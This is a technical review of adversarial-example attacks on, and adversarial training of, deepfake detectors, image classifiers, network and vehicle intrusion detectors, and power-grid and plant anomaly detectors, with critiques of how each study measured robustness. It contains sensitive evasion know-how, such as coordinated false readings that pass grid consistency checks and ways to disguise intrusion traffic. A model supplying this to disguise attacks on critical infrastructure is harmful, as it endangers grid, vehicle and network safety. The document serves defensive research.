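The 2026 study *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* comes closer to a security application. It tested five programs that label face images as real or manipulated. Xception, UCF and RECCE mainly analyse the image itself, while SPSL and SRM analyse traces in its frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness and colour vary across the image. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and FPBA, which alters both pixels and frequencies. All had a budget of 9/255, and PGD ran for only four steps.

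The detectors trained on FaceForensics++, which contains four kinds of manipulated face. The tests used that dataset and Celeb-DF-V2, whose fakes come from a different face-swapping method. Retraining started from scratch, with 80% clean and 20% adversarial images. Seven of the eleven training strategies used adversarial examples from an undefended detector of the same architecture, each with a different combination of the three attacks. Three others used a single attack computed on several detectors, and the last used all three attacks on all five detectors.

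The table gives the average percentage of attacked images that the detectors mislabelled. "Same architecture" means that the attacker's surrogate had the target's architecture.

| Training | Same architecture | Other architecture | Same architecture, new dataset | Other architecture, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| PGD only | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
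| PGD, several surrogates | 16.1 | 14.4 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
| Three attacks | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| Three attacks, all surrogates | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

On images from the training dataset, training on more varied adversarial examples gave better protection against attacks made with surrogates of other architectures. Attack success was 34.2% with PGD training alone. Adding attacks lowered it to 20.1%, adding surrogates to 14.4%, and adding both to 6.2%. The study concludes that using several attacks and surrogates is essential for robustness against realistic attackers.

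The numbers support a weaker conclusion. The attacks in the first column target the detectors as they were before retraining, as in C1 above, although the study calls this a white-box test. The 1.1% figure is especially misleading because these detectors had trained on examples from the same three attacks on the same undefended detector. PubDef also trained only on static examples, and a white-box attacker reduced its accuracy to zero.

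The all-surrogates strategy has a similar problem in the second column. Its training included examples from all five undefended detectors, which were also the only surrogates in the test. Its 6.2% therefore measures resistance to attacks and surrogates used in training, though on new images. The detectors trained on PGD alone, or on three attacks, were trained only on examples from their own architecture, so the second column does test them on held-out surrogates.

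The study also trained detectors on two of the three attacks and tested them on the third. Each cell shows the third attack's success rate, first against undefended detectors and then against detectors trained on the other two attacks.

| Attack left out | Same architecture | Other architecture | Same architecture, new dataset | Other architecture, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPBA | 85.8 → 35.7 | 59.9 → 39.9 | 45.5 → 64.1 | 51.5 → 66.2 |
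| FGSM | 71.7 → 29.7 | 56.5 → 38.9 | 48.4 → 55.5 | 49.2 → 56.5 |
| PGD | 99.6 → 29.7 | 89.8 → 39.5 | 65.1 → 68.1 | 66.7 → 72.9 |

The second column is the study's most realistic test on familiar data, because both the attack and the surrogate are new to the detector. About 39% to 40% of these attacks succeed, compared with 20.1% when only the surrogate is new and 6.2% when neither is. These figures come from different training strategies, so the differences between them don't measure exactly how much novelty helps an attacker. It would help to train on all three attacks with four of the detectors as surrogates and then attack from the fifth, but the study doesn't include this test.

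On the new dataset, detectors trained on two of the attacks were 3 to 19 points more vulnerable to the third than detectors with no defence. The study attributes such results to overfitting, in which detectors learn traces of the training attacks that don't carry over to other images.

Only the attacked images in these columns came from Celeb-DF-V2. The surrogates had all trained on FaceForensics++, like the targets. The poor results therefore show how a detector performs on unfamiliar images when the attacker has the detector's training data. In the original DUMB scheme, these columns would instead represent an attacker with different training data.

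Some of these errors would have occurred without an attack, because the success rate counts every attacked image that a detector mislabels. The undefended detectors were already much worse on the new dataset. Their AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real image, was 95.4% on FaceForensics++ but only 79.8% on Celeb-DF-V2. Training with all attacks and surrogates lowered the AUC to 94.3% on FaceForensics++ and raised it to 82.9% on Celeb-DF-V2.

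The detectors became slightly better at ranking clean images from the new dataset but made slightly more errors on attacked ones. Unlike AUC, the error rate depends on the threshold above which a detector calls an image fake. It is hard to tell how much of the error on attacked images comes from the attacks without the clean error rate at that threshold and separate counts of missed fakes and false alarms.

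### Attackers with adversarially trained surrogates

An attacker can use an adversarially trained surrogate, but neither of these DUMB-based studies of defended models included one. *Defense That Attacks* measured how much such a surrogate helps. It compared adversarially trained and ordinary versions of 36 ImageNet architectures. Its transfer tests used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions.

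The attack was MIG, which uses momentum and averages gradients along a path from a black image to the input. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 images attacked at ε = 16/255, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Surrogates | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets (%) | Accuracy of ordinary targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary | 48.1 | 32.9 |

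Against attacks from ordinary surrogates, the larger adversarially trained networks averaged 48.1% accuracy, a modest fall from the roughly 59% to 69% they scored on clean images. When the surrogates were also adversarially trained, accuracy dropped to 13.2%, lower than that of undefended targets under attacks from either kind of surrogate. The pattern also held when examples crafted on convolutional networks were used against vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and vice versa.

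Two other studies agree that adversarially trained surrogates work better against defended targets, but both found that ordinary surrogates work better against undefended ones. Djilani and colleagues found that ordinary surrogates fooled an undefended ResNet-50 more often, by an average of 35 percentage points. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, which tested nine attacks on 181 models, found an advantage of 49 points on CIFAR-10 and 25 on ImageNet.

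The most likely explanation is that the surrogates differed in robustness. *Defense That Attacks* trained its networks at a budget of 2/255 and attacked at 16/255, whereas the other two studies used highly robust models from RobustBench and smaller attack budgets. A slightly robust surrogate may learn features that many networks share without becoming too different from an ordinary network. If so, it would be a good choice for an attacker who does not know whether the target is defended. The studies also used different attacks and architectures, so confirming this explanation would require an experiment that varies only the surrogate's training budget.

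Djilani and colleagues also measured gradient alignment on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets were more similar to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary surrogates, even when the architectures were very different. This fits Demontis and colleagues' account, in which transfer depends partly on alignment. It also suggests that differences in training, which the DUMB scheme does not record, can matter more than differences in architecture.

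A robust surrogate helps an attacker, but less than access to the target's weights would. Against Swin-L, one of the most robust networks in the tests, the success rate of the transfer attack GHOST rose from 0.5% to 8.2% when its surrogate was robust. BASES, which also uses queries, reached only about half of the 26.0% achieved by AutoAttack, a white-box attack. Transferred examples from robust surrogates therefore expose more errors for training to correct than those from ordinary surrogates, but the white-box attack exposes the most.

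### Whether to reveal the defence

If attacks work better when the surrogate's training resembles the target's, a defender might gain by hiding whether the classifier has a defence at all. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* models this as a game. The defender chooses a defended or undefended target, the attacker chooses a defended or undefended surrogate, and the attacker's payoff is the target's error rate on attacked images. For one momentum-based attack, VNI-FGSM, the average error rates on ImageNet were:

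| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target, error (%) | Defended target, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the defender has to announce which target it chose, a defended target is better. The attacker responds with a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%.

A defender who keeps the choice secret can also make it at random. Let q be the probability of using an undefended target. The attacker's expected payoff is then:

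undefended surrogate: 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q)

defended surrogate: 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

The two error rates are both 36.07% at q ≈ 0.215. At that point the attacker gains nothing by switching surrogates, and no other value of q gives the defender a lower worst-case error. Secrecy therefore lowers the error rate by 0.34 points, but only if the defender deploys an undefended classifier about a fifth of the time. A defender who always uses a defended model gains nothing from hiding it, because the attacker can assume a defence.

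In the same game on CIFAR-10, a defended target has the lower error rate whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so the defender has no reason to randomise and secrecy makes no difference. When the attacker can also choose among all nine attacks, secrecy gains the defender 0.18 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10.

The study presents these results as evidence that transparency can conflict with security. The two do conflict within the game, but this gives the operator of a safety-critical classifier little reason for secrecy. Secrecy gains only a third of a point, and it requires regularly using a classifier that mislabels 58% of images when the attacker guesses correctly. The game also excludes white-box and query attacks, against which an undefended classifier is much weaker.

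Knowing how the defender trained the classifier could help an attacker more than knowing whether it has a defence. An attacker with a list of the training surrogates could look for a kind of model that is not on it, and PubDef was weakest against transfer attacks from such models. The game does not include this choice of model, so its finding that transparency harms the defender only slightly should not be extended to publishing the full training recipe.

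## Intrusion detection in computer and vehicle networks

An intruder has to send real traffic that still does its job once disguised, such as breaking into a server or giving a car's brakes a false command. This limits the changes an intruder can make, whereas an attacker who alters an image can usually change each pixel separately. A test that ignores this limit may give the attacker powers that no intruder has. It may also make a defence look good for spotting traffic that could never occur.

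### What a flow-based detector sees

A flow-based intrusion detector reads one record for each flow (the packets that two machines exchange over one connection), not the contents of the packets. The record gives the protocol, the duration, the number of packets and bytes in each direction, and statistics on the time between packets. In *Deep Neural Mobile Networking*, Zhang (2020) trained three neural networks on 65 such features, using a public dataset of nearly 17 million flows, 16% of them attacks.

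An intruder controls some of these features much better than others:

| Features | What the intruder can do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between the intruder's own packets, extra bytes | Increase them fairly freely | Waiting or padding seldom breaks an attack |
| Duration, packet rate, average and longest gap | Change them only together | They all depend on the same packet times |
| Protocol and port of the attacked service, the target's replies | Change them little or not at all | The attack needs that service, and the target decides how to answer |

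A flow of three packets with gaps of 10 and 30 ms has an average gap of 20 ms, a standard deviation of 10 ms, a duration of 40 ms and a rate of 75 packets a second. If an intruder delays the last packet by 4 ms, five features change: the longest gap becomes 34 ms, the average 22 ms, the standard deviation 12 ms, the duration 44 ms and the rate about 68 packets a second. A feature-space attack could change any one of these features alone and produce a record that no three packets could generate.

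Zhang tried to rule out such records. The attacks could alter only 22 features, mostly timing features, and each by at most 20%. The average gap, plus or minus one standard deviation, also had to stay between the shortest and longest gaps. These rules help, but they don't guarantee that a matching flow exists. In the example, an attack could lower the average to 18 ms and the standard deviation to 8 ms and still pass, although gaps of 10 and 30 ms can only average 20. The rules also reject some real traffic. Gaps of 10, 10 and 40 ms fail because their average (20) minus their standard deviation (14) is less than the shortest gap.

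Two other choices make the attacks less realistic. The 22 features include the time between packets that the target sends back, which an intruder can influence only indirectly. Zhang also removed the flow's duration from the detector's inputs because changing the timing would change it, but kept the packet rate, which the attacks left unchanged. Zhang's altered flows are edited records, though they are closer to sendable traffic than the output of an unrestricted feature-space attack.

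Zhang used five query attacks designed for image classifiers on 50,000 hostile flows. After each attempt, the attacker learns only whether the flow got through, for example from the target's acknowledgement. Zhang reports that three defences greatly reduced the attacks' success: voting among several models, ensemble adversarial training, and a monitor for suspicious series of queries.

### Fifteen detectors and eight attacks

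*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) tested many more types of detector, without Zhang's restrictions on the features. The data were 6.3 million flow records covering twenty kinds of intrusion, with every feature rescaled to between 0 and 1.

Alatawi used eight attacks to compute all the adversarial examples on one surrogate, a neural network with two hidden layers. The attacks included FGSM and PGD. DeepFool searches for the shortest way across the classifier's boundary, JSMA changes a few influential features, and two versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack search for small changes that alter the label. The other two, ZOO and HopSkipJump, use only a model's outputs. Alatawi then tested fifteen detectors on the altered records. This was a white-box test for the surrogate and a transfer test for the other fourteen, which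 included decision trees, linear models and another neural network.

Attack recall, the share of hostile flows that a detector flags, fell from 0.87 to 0.67 on average. The 0.67 understates the damage because it pools about 205,000 altered attacks with 231,000 unaltered ones. The table separates them for some detectors. Its last two columns are calculated from Alatawi's published scores and the test set sizes, so rounding could shift them by up to two points.

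| Undefended detector | Unaltered attacks flagged (%) | All attacks flagged (%) | Altered attacks missed (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate network | 92 | 57 | 82 | 2 |
| Random forest | 97 | 65 | 71 | 1 |
| Other neural network | 91 | 80 | 32 | 1 |
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 98 | 87 | 25 | 6 |
| Average of all fifteen | 87 | 67 | 56 | 9 |

LightGBM missed the fewest altered attacks but flagged about 6% of normal traffic. Some of its apparent robustness may come from flagging more traffic of every kind. The neural network in the third row missed somewhat more of the altered attacks but raised far fewer false alarms. A few weak detectors, including one that flagged roughly 65% of normal flows, raise the average false alarm rate.

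### What the attack success rates average

Alatawi reports in the abstract that the best defence reduced average attack success from 0.41 to 0.03, but gives 0.56 for the undefended detectors in the results sections without explaining the difference.

The other published figures support 0.56. The recall figures imply that the detectors missed about 56% of the altered attacks. Alatawi's Robustness Index, which combines three scores, gives nearly the same answer:

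index = (balanced accuracy + F1 − attack success + 1) / 3

Balanced accuracy is the share of each class that the detector labels correctly, averaged across classes, and F1 combines recall with the share of alerts that are correct. The undefended detectors averaged 0.79 on balanced accuracy, 0.80 on F1 and 0.68 on the index, which implies an attack success rate of 0.55. An attack success rate of 0.41 would have given an index of about 0.73.

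The 0.56 is an average over fifteen detectors and eight attacks. It probably includes some attacks the detectors would have missed anyway, since they missed 13% of unaltered ones. After Alatawi retrained the detectors on adversarial examples, the average fell to 0.25. Alatawi calls this a reduction of 44.46%, but it is about 55%.

The 0.03 comes from one ensemble of LightGBM models trained on adversarial examples. Alatawi chose LightGBM because it had the best index among the retrained detectors. Undefended LightGBM already missed only about 25% of altered attacks, so comparing the ensemble with the average undefended detector exaggerates the benefit of the defence.

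The 0.03 is also an average over eight attacks, seven of which never evaded the ensemble, while ZOO evaded it 27% of the time. Single adversarially trained detectors had a similar weakness. PGD evaded them only 5% of the time, but ZOO did so 44% of the time and one of the Carlini–Wagner attacks 39%. Combining undefended detectors by voting or with a further model did not help on average, and attacks succeeded 52% to 60% of the time.

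### What the defended detectors may have learned

For the defence tests, Alatawi added a third class, "adversarial", to the original "normal" and "attack". An altered attack counts as successful only if the detector labels it normal, so the detector can succeed by recognising traces of the attack software without getting better at recognising the underlying intrusion.

A second classifier learned those traces well enough to identify the attack method behind an altered record with 97% accuracy, and it made almost no errors on FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and ZOO. Some of the traces may be values that no real flow could have, such as a fractional number of packets. An intruder who sent real packets would not leave such traces, so the detector might miss the attack.

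The training and test examples also came from the same surrogate and the same eight attacks, which breaks the rule of testing on held-out surrogates. Alatawi did not compute new attacks against the retrained detectors, so the 0.03 does not measure white-box robustness. Alatawi limits the claim to the attacks tested and describes the work as "feature-level robustness analysis rather than packet-level attack realizability".

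It is therefore unclear how much training on edited records protects against traffic that an attacker could actually send. Comparing Alatawi's and Zhang's results cannot settle this, because the two studies used different traffic, detectors and attacks. A direct test would train one detector on unrestricted feature-space examples and another on altered traffic that had been sent over a real network, then attack both with the same new packets.

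### Repeated tries and false alarms

A success rate of 3% sounds low, but an intruder may try more than once. If each try evades the detector with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try independently has a 3% chance of evading detection, an intruder has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 23 tries and a 95% chance in 100. If the chance per try is 25%, the average for Alatawi's adversarially trained detectors, the intruder has a 58% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries.

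Real tries are seldom independent. A detector with no random component gives the same result every time it receives the same flow. Success also depends on the method. Suppose an intruder picks one of Alatawi's eight attacks at random and uses it for all 23 tries. The intruder has a one in eight chance of picking ZOO, which would almost certainly succeed at least once if its tries were independent. The other seven attacks would always fail. The overall chance of success is therefore only about 12.5%, not 50%, although the average success rate per try is still 3%. An intruder who knows that ZOO works best has a 61% chance of succeeding within three tries.

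In a query attack, the chance of success tends to rise with each try as the attacker learns from failures, but the defender can learn from them too. If the network blocks the intruder after the first alert, a 3% chance per try remains a 3% chance overall, unless the intruder can return from another address. An intrusion may also need several flows to pass unnoticed. If it needs ten, each with an independent 56% chance, the chance that all ten get through is 0.3%. However, flows from the same intrusion tend to resemble each other, so a detector that misses one is likely to miss others.

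False alarms accumulate in the same way. If a defence raises the false-alarm rate by one percentage point, a million benign flows produce 10,000 more alerts. Analysts would need more than 800 hours to check them at five minutes each. Suppose the same traffic also contains 100 hostile flows, and the defence lowers the share missed from 56% to 3%. It then catches 53 more attacks, and analysts receive about 190 extra false alerts for each additional attack caught.

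Alatawi reports balanced accuracy and F1 of 0.98 for the defended ensemble. With this mix of test data, those scores could mean a false alarm rate from near zero to about 2%, or 20,000 false alerts per million benign flows. An operator would need the actual rate before deciding whether to use the ensemble.

Alerts can also look more reliable in tests than they would be in practice, because test datasets contain so many attacks. In Zhang's tests, 96.8% of one detector's alerts were correct, and it flagged 95.4% of the hostile flows. Since 16% of the flows were hostile, these figures imply a false alarm rate of about 0.6%. If only 100 flows in a million were hostile, the same detector would raise about 6,200 alerts, of which only 95 would be correct.

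### Attacks on a car's internal network

A controller area network (CAN) links the small computers, called electronic control units, that run a car's engine, brakes and other systems. The units share one communication line, and each receives every message. A message contains an identifier, which sets the message's priority, and up to eight bytes of data. The basic protocol does not verify the sender, so an intruder who gains access to the network can imitate a control unit.

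A CAN intrusion detector typically uses a message's identifier, its data bytes and the time since the last message with the same identifier. The attack determines which of these an intruder can disguise. Flooding the network with high-priority messages depends on their identifier and timing, but the messages can contain any data. A false sensor reading depends on the data, so changing the bytes to avoid detection may also change the effect on the car.

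In *CANEDERLI*, Marchiori and Conti (2024) tested several attacks and neural network designs on CAN traffic and found that adversarial examples transferred strongly. They proposed a form of white-box adversarial training that repeatedly generates attacks against the current version of the detector, with a perturbation budget that grows during each pass through the data. They report that it outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on adversarial examples.

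In *Adapt or Get Schooled*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Viti found errors in their code that make those results hard to interpret. The attack software was designed for features between 0 and 1 and forced its outputs into that range, but identifiers and message lengths can be much larger. The code also removed letters from hexadecimal identifiers instead of converting the identifiers to decimal, so 1A0 and 1B0 would both have become 10. Some of the adversarial messages could not have existed on a real network, and a detector could have learned to recognise them for that reason.

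Viti corrected the method and restricted the attacks to the data bytes of hostile messages, leaving the identifier and timing unchanged. The software rounded each altered byte to a whole number after every attack step. The resulting messages have a valid format, but Viti did not test on a car whether they still had the intended effect.

### White-box and transferred examples in CAN training

Viti compared ordinary training with two kinds of adversarial training. Self-adaptive training, the corrected version of Marchiori and Conti's method, uses white-box examples, computed on the detector itself. Teacher-guided training uses transferred examples, computed on a separate, frozen network that has had only ordinary training. Viti did not test a mixture of the two. Both methods used four attacks with a budget of 0.2, about 51 of the 255 steps in a byte's range. For each hostile message, the loss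 gave equal weight to the original and its four altered versions.

The detectors used three designs. The simplest, a fully connected network, took one message at a time as input, while a convolutional network and an LSTM (a network with an internal memory) took 40 consecutive messages. Viti tested them on traffic from five cars, using DeepFool and 50-step attacks with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

Viti distinguishes white-box attackers from grey-box attackers, who have the detector's training data and compute examples on another detector trained on those data. The DUMB scheme distinguishes more kinds of attacker. The last column of the table shows how often examples computed on each detector fooled the others. All figures are average success rates in per cent.

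| Network | Training | White-box | Grey-box | Its examples against other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Ordinary | 11.5 | 86.9 | 22.7 |
| Fully connected | Self-adaptive | 26.8 | 50.9 | 37.4 |
| Fully connected | Teacher-guided | 23.0 | 51.2 | 26.0 |
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 10.6 | 41.2 | 29.5 |
| Convolutional | Self-adaptive | 4.6 | 26.4 | 56.1 |
| Convolutional | Teacher-guided | 5.4 | 24.4 | 37.4 |
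| LSTM | Ordinary | 8.1 | 23.4 | 44.5 |
| LSTM | Self-adaptive | 4.6 | 17.4 | 55.6 |
| LSTM | Teacher-guided | 4.5 | 20.8 | 42.8 |

For the convolutional network and the LSTM, both kinds of adversarial training roughly halved the success of white-box attacks and lowered that of grey-box attacks, but neither kind was clearly better. Teacher-guided training has an advantage in the grey-box test because the models used to generate the attacks probably include the teacher whose examples it trained on.

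The fully connected network seems to become more vulnerable to white-box attacks after adversarial training. Viti attributes this mainly to the test, which attacks only hostile messages that the detector has already flagged. On the Chevrolet Impala, the ordinary network flagged none, so that car did not count towards its average. The self-adaptive network flagged about a third, and the attack could then disguise nearly all of those.

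Grey-box attacks also have a higher success rate than white-box ones, which would normally suggest gradient masking, but the two rates cannot be compared directly because they have different denominators. The white-box rate is the share of all the hostile messages that the detector had flagged. The grey-box rate leaves out the failures, because it includes only altered messages that had already fooled the detector on which they were computed.

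A white-box success rate of about 10% is still low for undefended networks. The detectors may rely heavily on the identifier and timing, which the attacks could not change. The attacks may also have been too weak, because rounding after every step can stop them from making progress. At a budget of 0.1, each step moved a byte by 0.51 of a unit, which rounds up to one, but a change of less than half a unit would have rounded back to zero. DeepFool makes small changes where the gradient is small, so rounding may have erased many of them. Rounding less often during the search, and then checking the final message, would help separate these explanations.

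Self-adaptive training made the networks better surrogates for an attacker. Examples computed on the convolutional network fooled other detectors 56.1% of the time after self-adaptive training, compared with 29.5% after ordinary training. The increase was smaller with teacher-guided training, and the LSTM showed no increase. *Defense That Attacks* found a similar effect on images. A car maker that adversarially trains its detectors therefore has a further reason to protect their weights.

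### False alarms and missed attacks on CAN traffic

Viti concludes that adversarial training did not reduce performance on unaltered traffic and often improved it. The LSTM's average F1, for example, rose from 0.77 to 0.86 with self-adaptive training. That gain came entirely from the Impala, where self-adaptive training reduced the LSTM's false alarms from 10,347 to 129. Without the Impala, the average fell from 0.87 to 0.86.

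Some changes are visible in the results for individual cars but not in the averages. On the Chevrolet Spark, self-adaptive training reduced the fully connected network's missed attacks from 1,026 to none, out of 7,395 hostile messages, but raised false alarms from 2 to 1,568, about 2.1% of the benign messages. At that rate, a vehicle network carrying 1,000 benign messages a second would have about 21 false alarms every second. A detector that blocked each flagged message could interfere with the car's normal operation.

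On the Subaru Forester, the errors moved in the other direction. Self-adaptive training reduced the LSTM's false alarms from 1,823 to 35, but raised its missed attacks from 12,456 to 13,482, out of about 19,000 hostile sequences. Even the ordinary LSTM caught only about a third of them, so an intruder could often send the attack without altering it to avoid detection. The low success rate of white-box attacks on that model is therefore weak evidence of how safe the car would be.

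In the data for the Impala and the Forester, each type of attack on each car typically has only two different hostile messages in the training data and two in the test data, repeated many times. A detector that happens to recognise one of the two test messages can therefore gain a large share of the score. The other three cars have more varied attacks but less data overall, and most detectors had almost perfect scores on them.

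Viti did not test an attacker who lacked the training data, but cites earlier work by Longari and colleagues that found little difference between attackers with and without it. If that holds for these detectors, keeping the training data secret would provide little protection. An intruder could buy a car of the same model, record its traffic and train a surrogate on the recordings.

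## Power grids and industrial control systems

An attacker who wants to fool a classifier in a power grid or a water plant usually has to falsify measurements. These describe physical quantities that depend on each other, such as the power entering and leaving a substation, and operators already check them for consistency. The checks rule out many of the inputs that an attack designed for images would produce. They are much less effective against an attacker who changes several readings together.

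### Classifiers in grids and plants

| Classifier | What it reads | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Power-quality classifier | A short stretch of voltage or current | Whether the waveform is normal and, if not, what kind of disturbance it contains |
| Fault classifier | Voltage and current at a protective relay | Whether there is a short circuit, of what type and where |
| Stability classifier | Grid measurements around a disturbance | Whether the grid will remain stable |
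| Falsified-data detector | Measurements from across the grid | Whether someone has tampered with them |
| Plant anomaly detector | Readings from sensors, pumps and valves | Whether the process is running normally |

Some of these tools have already moved beyond laboratory research. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, describe a European project, iTesla, that built a toolbox of decision trees to assess the security of the continent's transmission grid. Learned models are harder to apply to fault classification. Conventional relays infer the type of fault indirectly, for example from the impedance they measure, according to *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025). A learned model may also have to separate faults from harmless events that resemble them, as *EvEMTBench*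 (2026) points out. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026) criticises accuracy and F1, the usual scores for such models, because they ignore the different consequences of an unnecessary trip and a missed one.

Many plant detectors learn only from normal operation. The classical method, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the few combinations of readings that explain most of the normal variation and flags readings that depart from them. Adversarial training needs labelled attacks or a substitute, so a defender can't apply it directly to these detectors.

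### What physical laws rule out

Suppose one line brings 100 MW into a substation and two others carry away 60 and 40 MW, ignoring losses. The operator's check raises an alarm if the reported inflow and total outflow differ by more than 3 MW. An FGSM attack with a budget of 5 MW moves each of the three readings up or down by 5 MW. Three equal changes can't cancel out, so the mismatch is either 5 or 15 MW, and all eight possible combinations trigger the alarm. An attacker who raises the inflow and one outflow by the same amount, whether 5 or 30 MW, creates no mismatch.

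If adversarial training found the worst change within the 5 MW budget, it would also protect against the consistent changes within it. But resisting inputs that the existing check already rejects would use some of the classifier's capacity and might lower its clean accuracy. In practice, training uses a limited set of examples, and a classifier can lower its loss on impossible ones just by learning to detect the mismatch. It then duplicates the check and is no more robust to a coordinated attack. The 30 MW attack is outside the training budget.

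A better training attack would restore consistency after each step. PGD's projection Π already returns the input to within ε, and the defender could extend it to keep inflow equal to total outflow. Attackers have used the same idea. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites a method that runs PGD only along physically consistent directions, because detectors reject changes that ignore the links between channels.

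Grid operators check measurements for consistency using state estimation, which combines many overlapping measurements to estimate voltages across the network. Bad-data detection then flags readings that don't fit the estimate. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) tested an attack against bad-data detection and ten learned detectors. The attack learns the relations between power and voltage from past measurements and changes only the channels that the attacker controls. It averaged 18.7% on a score that combines stealth with physical impact, compared with 5.6% for the best competing attack. An attacker therefore doesn't need the operator's model of the grid to produce physically consistent readings.

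*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) similarly concluded that constraints in general gave significant resistance to attacks that ignored them, but that attacks designed to account for them still succeeded.

The number of sensors the attacker controls also matters. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises two earlier studies of industrial plants. Erba and colleagues found that replaying old readings worked poorly unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the monitored features, presumably because the replayed readings clashed with the live ones. Their learned attacks needed only a subset of the sensors and transferred between three types of neural network. Zizzo and colleagues hid real attacks on a water plant by changing an average of 2.87 of the 12 monitored sensors. The paper's own attack changes when network observations arrive but not their values, so checking the values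 would not detect it.

A single ε for every sensor makes little sense in a plant, because it would make some training examples trivial and others impossible. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) set separate limits for each channel of a simulated chemical process. The fastest permitted change ranged from 0.053 to 275.67 units a second, a factor of about 5,200, partly because the channels measure different quantities.

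### The 2022 power-quality study

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense Methods for Power Quality Recognition*, attacked a convolutional network that sorts signals into 17 categories, including normal, sag (a dip in voltage), flicker and notch. They used mathematical formulas to generate 255,000 signals, each with 640 values covering a fifth of a second, and kept a quarter of the signals for testing. The network had 98.46% accuracy on signals that had not been attacked.

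The signal-specific attack searches for the smallest perturbation, measured by the ℓ2 norm, that changes the label of one signal. The signal-agnostic attack computes a single perturbation that changes the labels of as many signals as possible. For the transfer tests, the attacker had between 5% and 20% of the training data and trained surrogate models with either the target's architecture or a slightly different one. The last column of the table gives the range over these settings.

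| Attack | Average size of change (% of signal) | Mislabelled, white-box (%) | Mislabelled, transferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 77 | 88 | Not tested |
| Signal-specific | 0.5 | 98 | 3.5–5.3 |
| Signal-agnostic | 2.6 | 74 | 72.6–76.1 |

The signal-specific attack hardly transfers. It stops as soon as it crosses the surrogate's boundary, and the target's boundary is probably in a slightly different place. The signal-agnostic perturbation fools the target about as often when it is computed on a surrogate as when it is computed on the target itself. Tian and colleagues present this as an advantage of signal-agnostic attacks, but their perturbation was also about five times larger, and a larger perturbation can fool the target even when its direction is slightly wrong. Testing both attacks at the same size would show whether the difference in transfer comes from the type of attack or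 the size of the perturbation.

The signal-agnostic attack is also easier to use in real time. Computing a signal-specific perturbation took 0.22 seconds, slightly longer than the signal lasts, whereas adding the precomputed one took about two microseconds.

Under the signal-agnostic attack, the classifier often labelled signals from all 16 other categories "notch", but it labelled no type of disturbance "normal" more often than the chance rate of one in 17. The attack therefore caused false alarms and wrong diagnoses much more than it hid disturbances. An attacker who wanted to hide a disturbance would need a targeted attack, which the study did not include.

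For the defence, they computed signal-specific examples once on the trained network, then continued training it on both these and the clean signals. The table gives average accuracy on the test signals in per cent.

| Extra passes through the data | Clean signals | Signals attacked before retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| 10 | 83.1 | 93.3 |

The rise from 2.1% to 93.3% is in accuracy on transferred static examples, not robust accuracy, because the attacked signals were generated from the network before it was retrained. An attacker can always leave a signal unaltered, so true robust accuracy cannot be higher than the 83.1% on clean signals. The defended network labels the attacked signals correctly more often than clean ones, and may have learned to recognise the old perturbations. Its clean accuracy fell by about 15 points, which could be worse than the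 attack for a monitor that mostly sees normal signals. The results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 5 to 11 points.

Tian and colleagues generated new attacks against the retrained networks, but they reported the size of the change needed rather than robust accuracy. After three extra passes, the average change needed had tripled. If it started at 0.5% of the signal, it would have reached about 1.5%, still less than the signal-agnostic perturbation. This is evidence of improvement against white-box attacks, though much less impressive than the 93.3%. They didn't repeat the transfer tests on the retrained networks. Training on FGSM examples, which have very large changes, could make the networks easier to fool.

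### Adversarial training on grid and plant data since 2025

*QSTAformer* (2025) comes closer to the test that mixed training needs. It applies adversarial training to a classifier of short-term voltage stability and uses three attacks (PGD, PGD with momentum, and Carlini–Wagner) in both white-box and gray-box settings. Without adversarial training, accuracy fell sharply in both settings as the perturbation grew, though the gray-box attacker needed larger perturbations. With it, *QSTAformer* reports overall accuracy of at least 95% and a loss of no more than 5%. It is unclear whether the white-box examples came from the retrained model or the original one. If they came from the original, the 95% is not a white-box result.

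Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, used only transferred examples for adversarial training. Their data came from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working plant in Singapore with 51 sensors and actuators. Its operators recorded seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 attacks. Starting from the recorded attacks, the team used JSMA to compute 112,480 adversarial examples on a neural network. They added these to the normal data and trained three detectors based on decision trees on the combined set.

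The detectors reached 95% accuracy on the recorded attack data. Mustafa and colleagues say these data were not used in training, but the training examples were altered copies of the same attacks. The test also contained no adversarial examples, so the 95% is clean accuracy and doesn't show how the detectors perform under white-box or transfer attacks.

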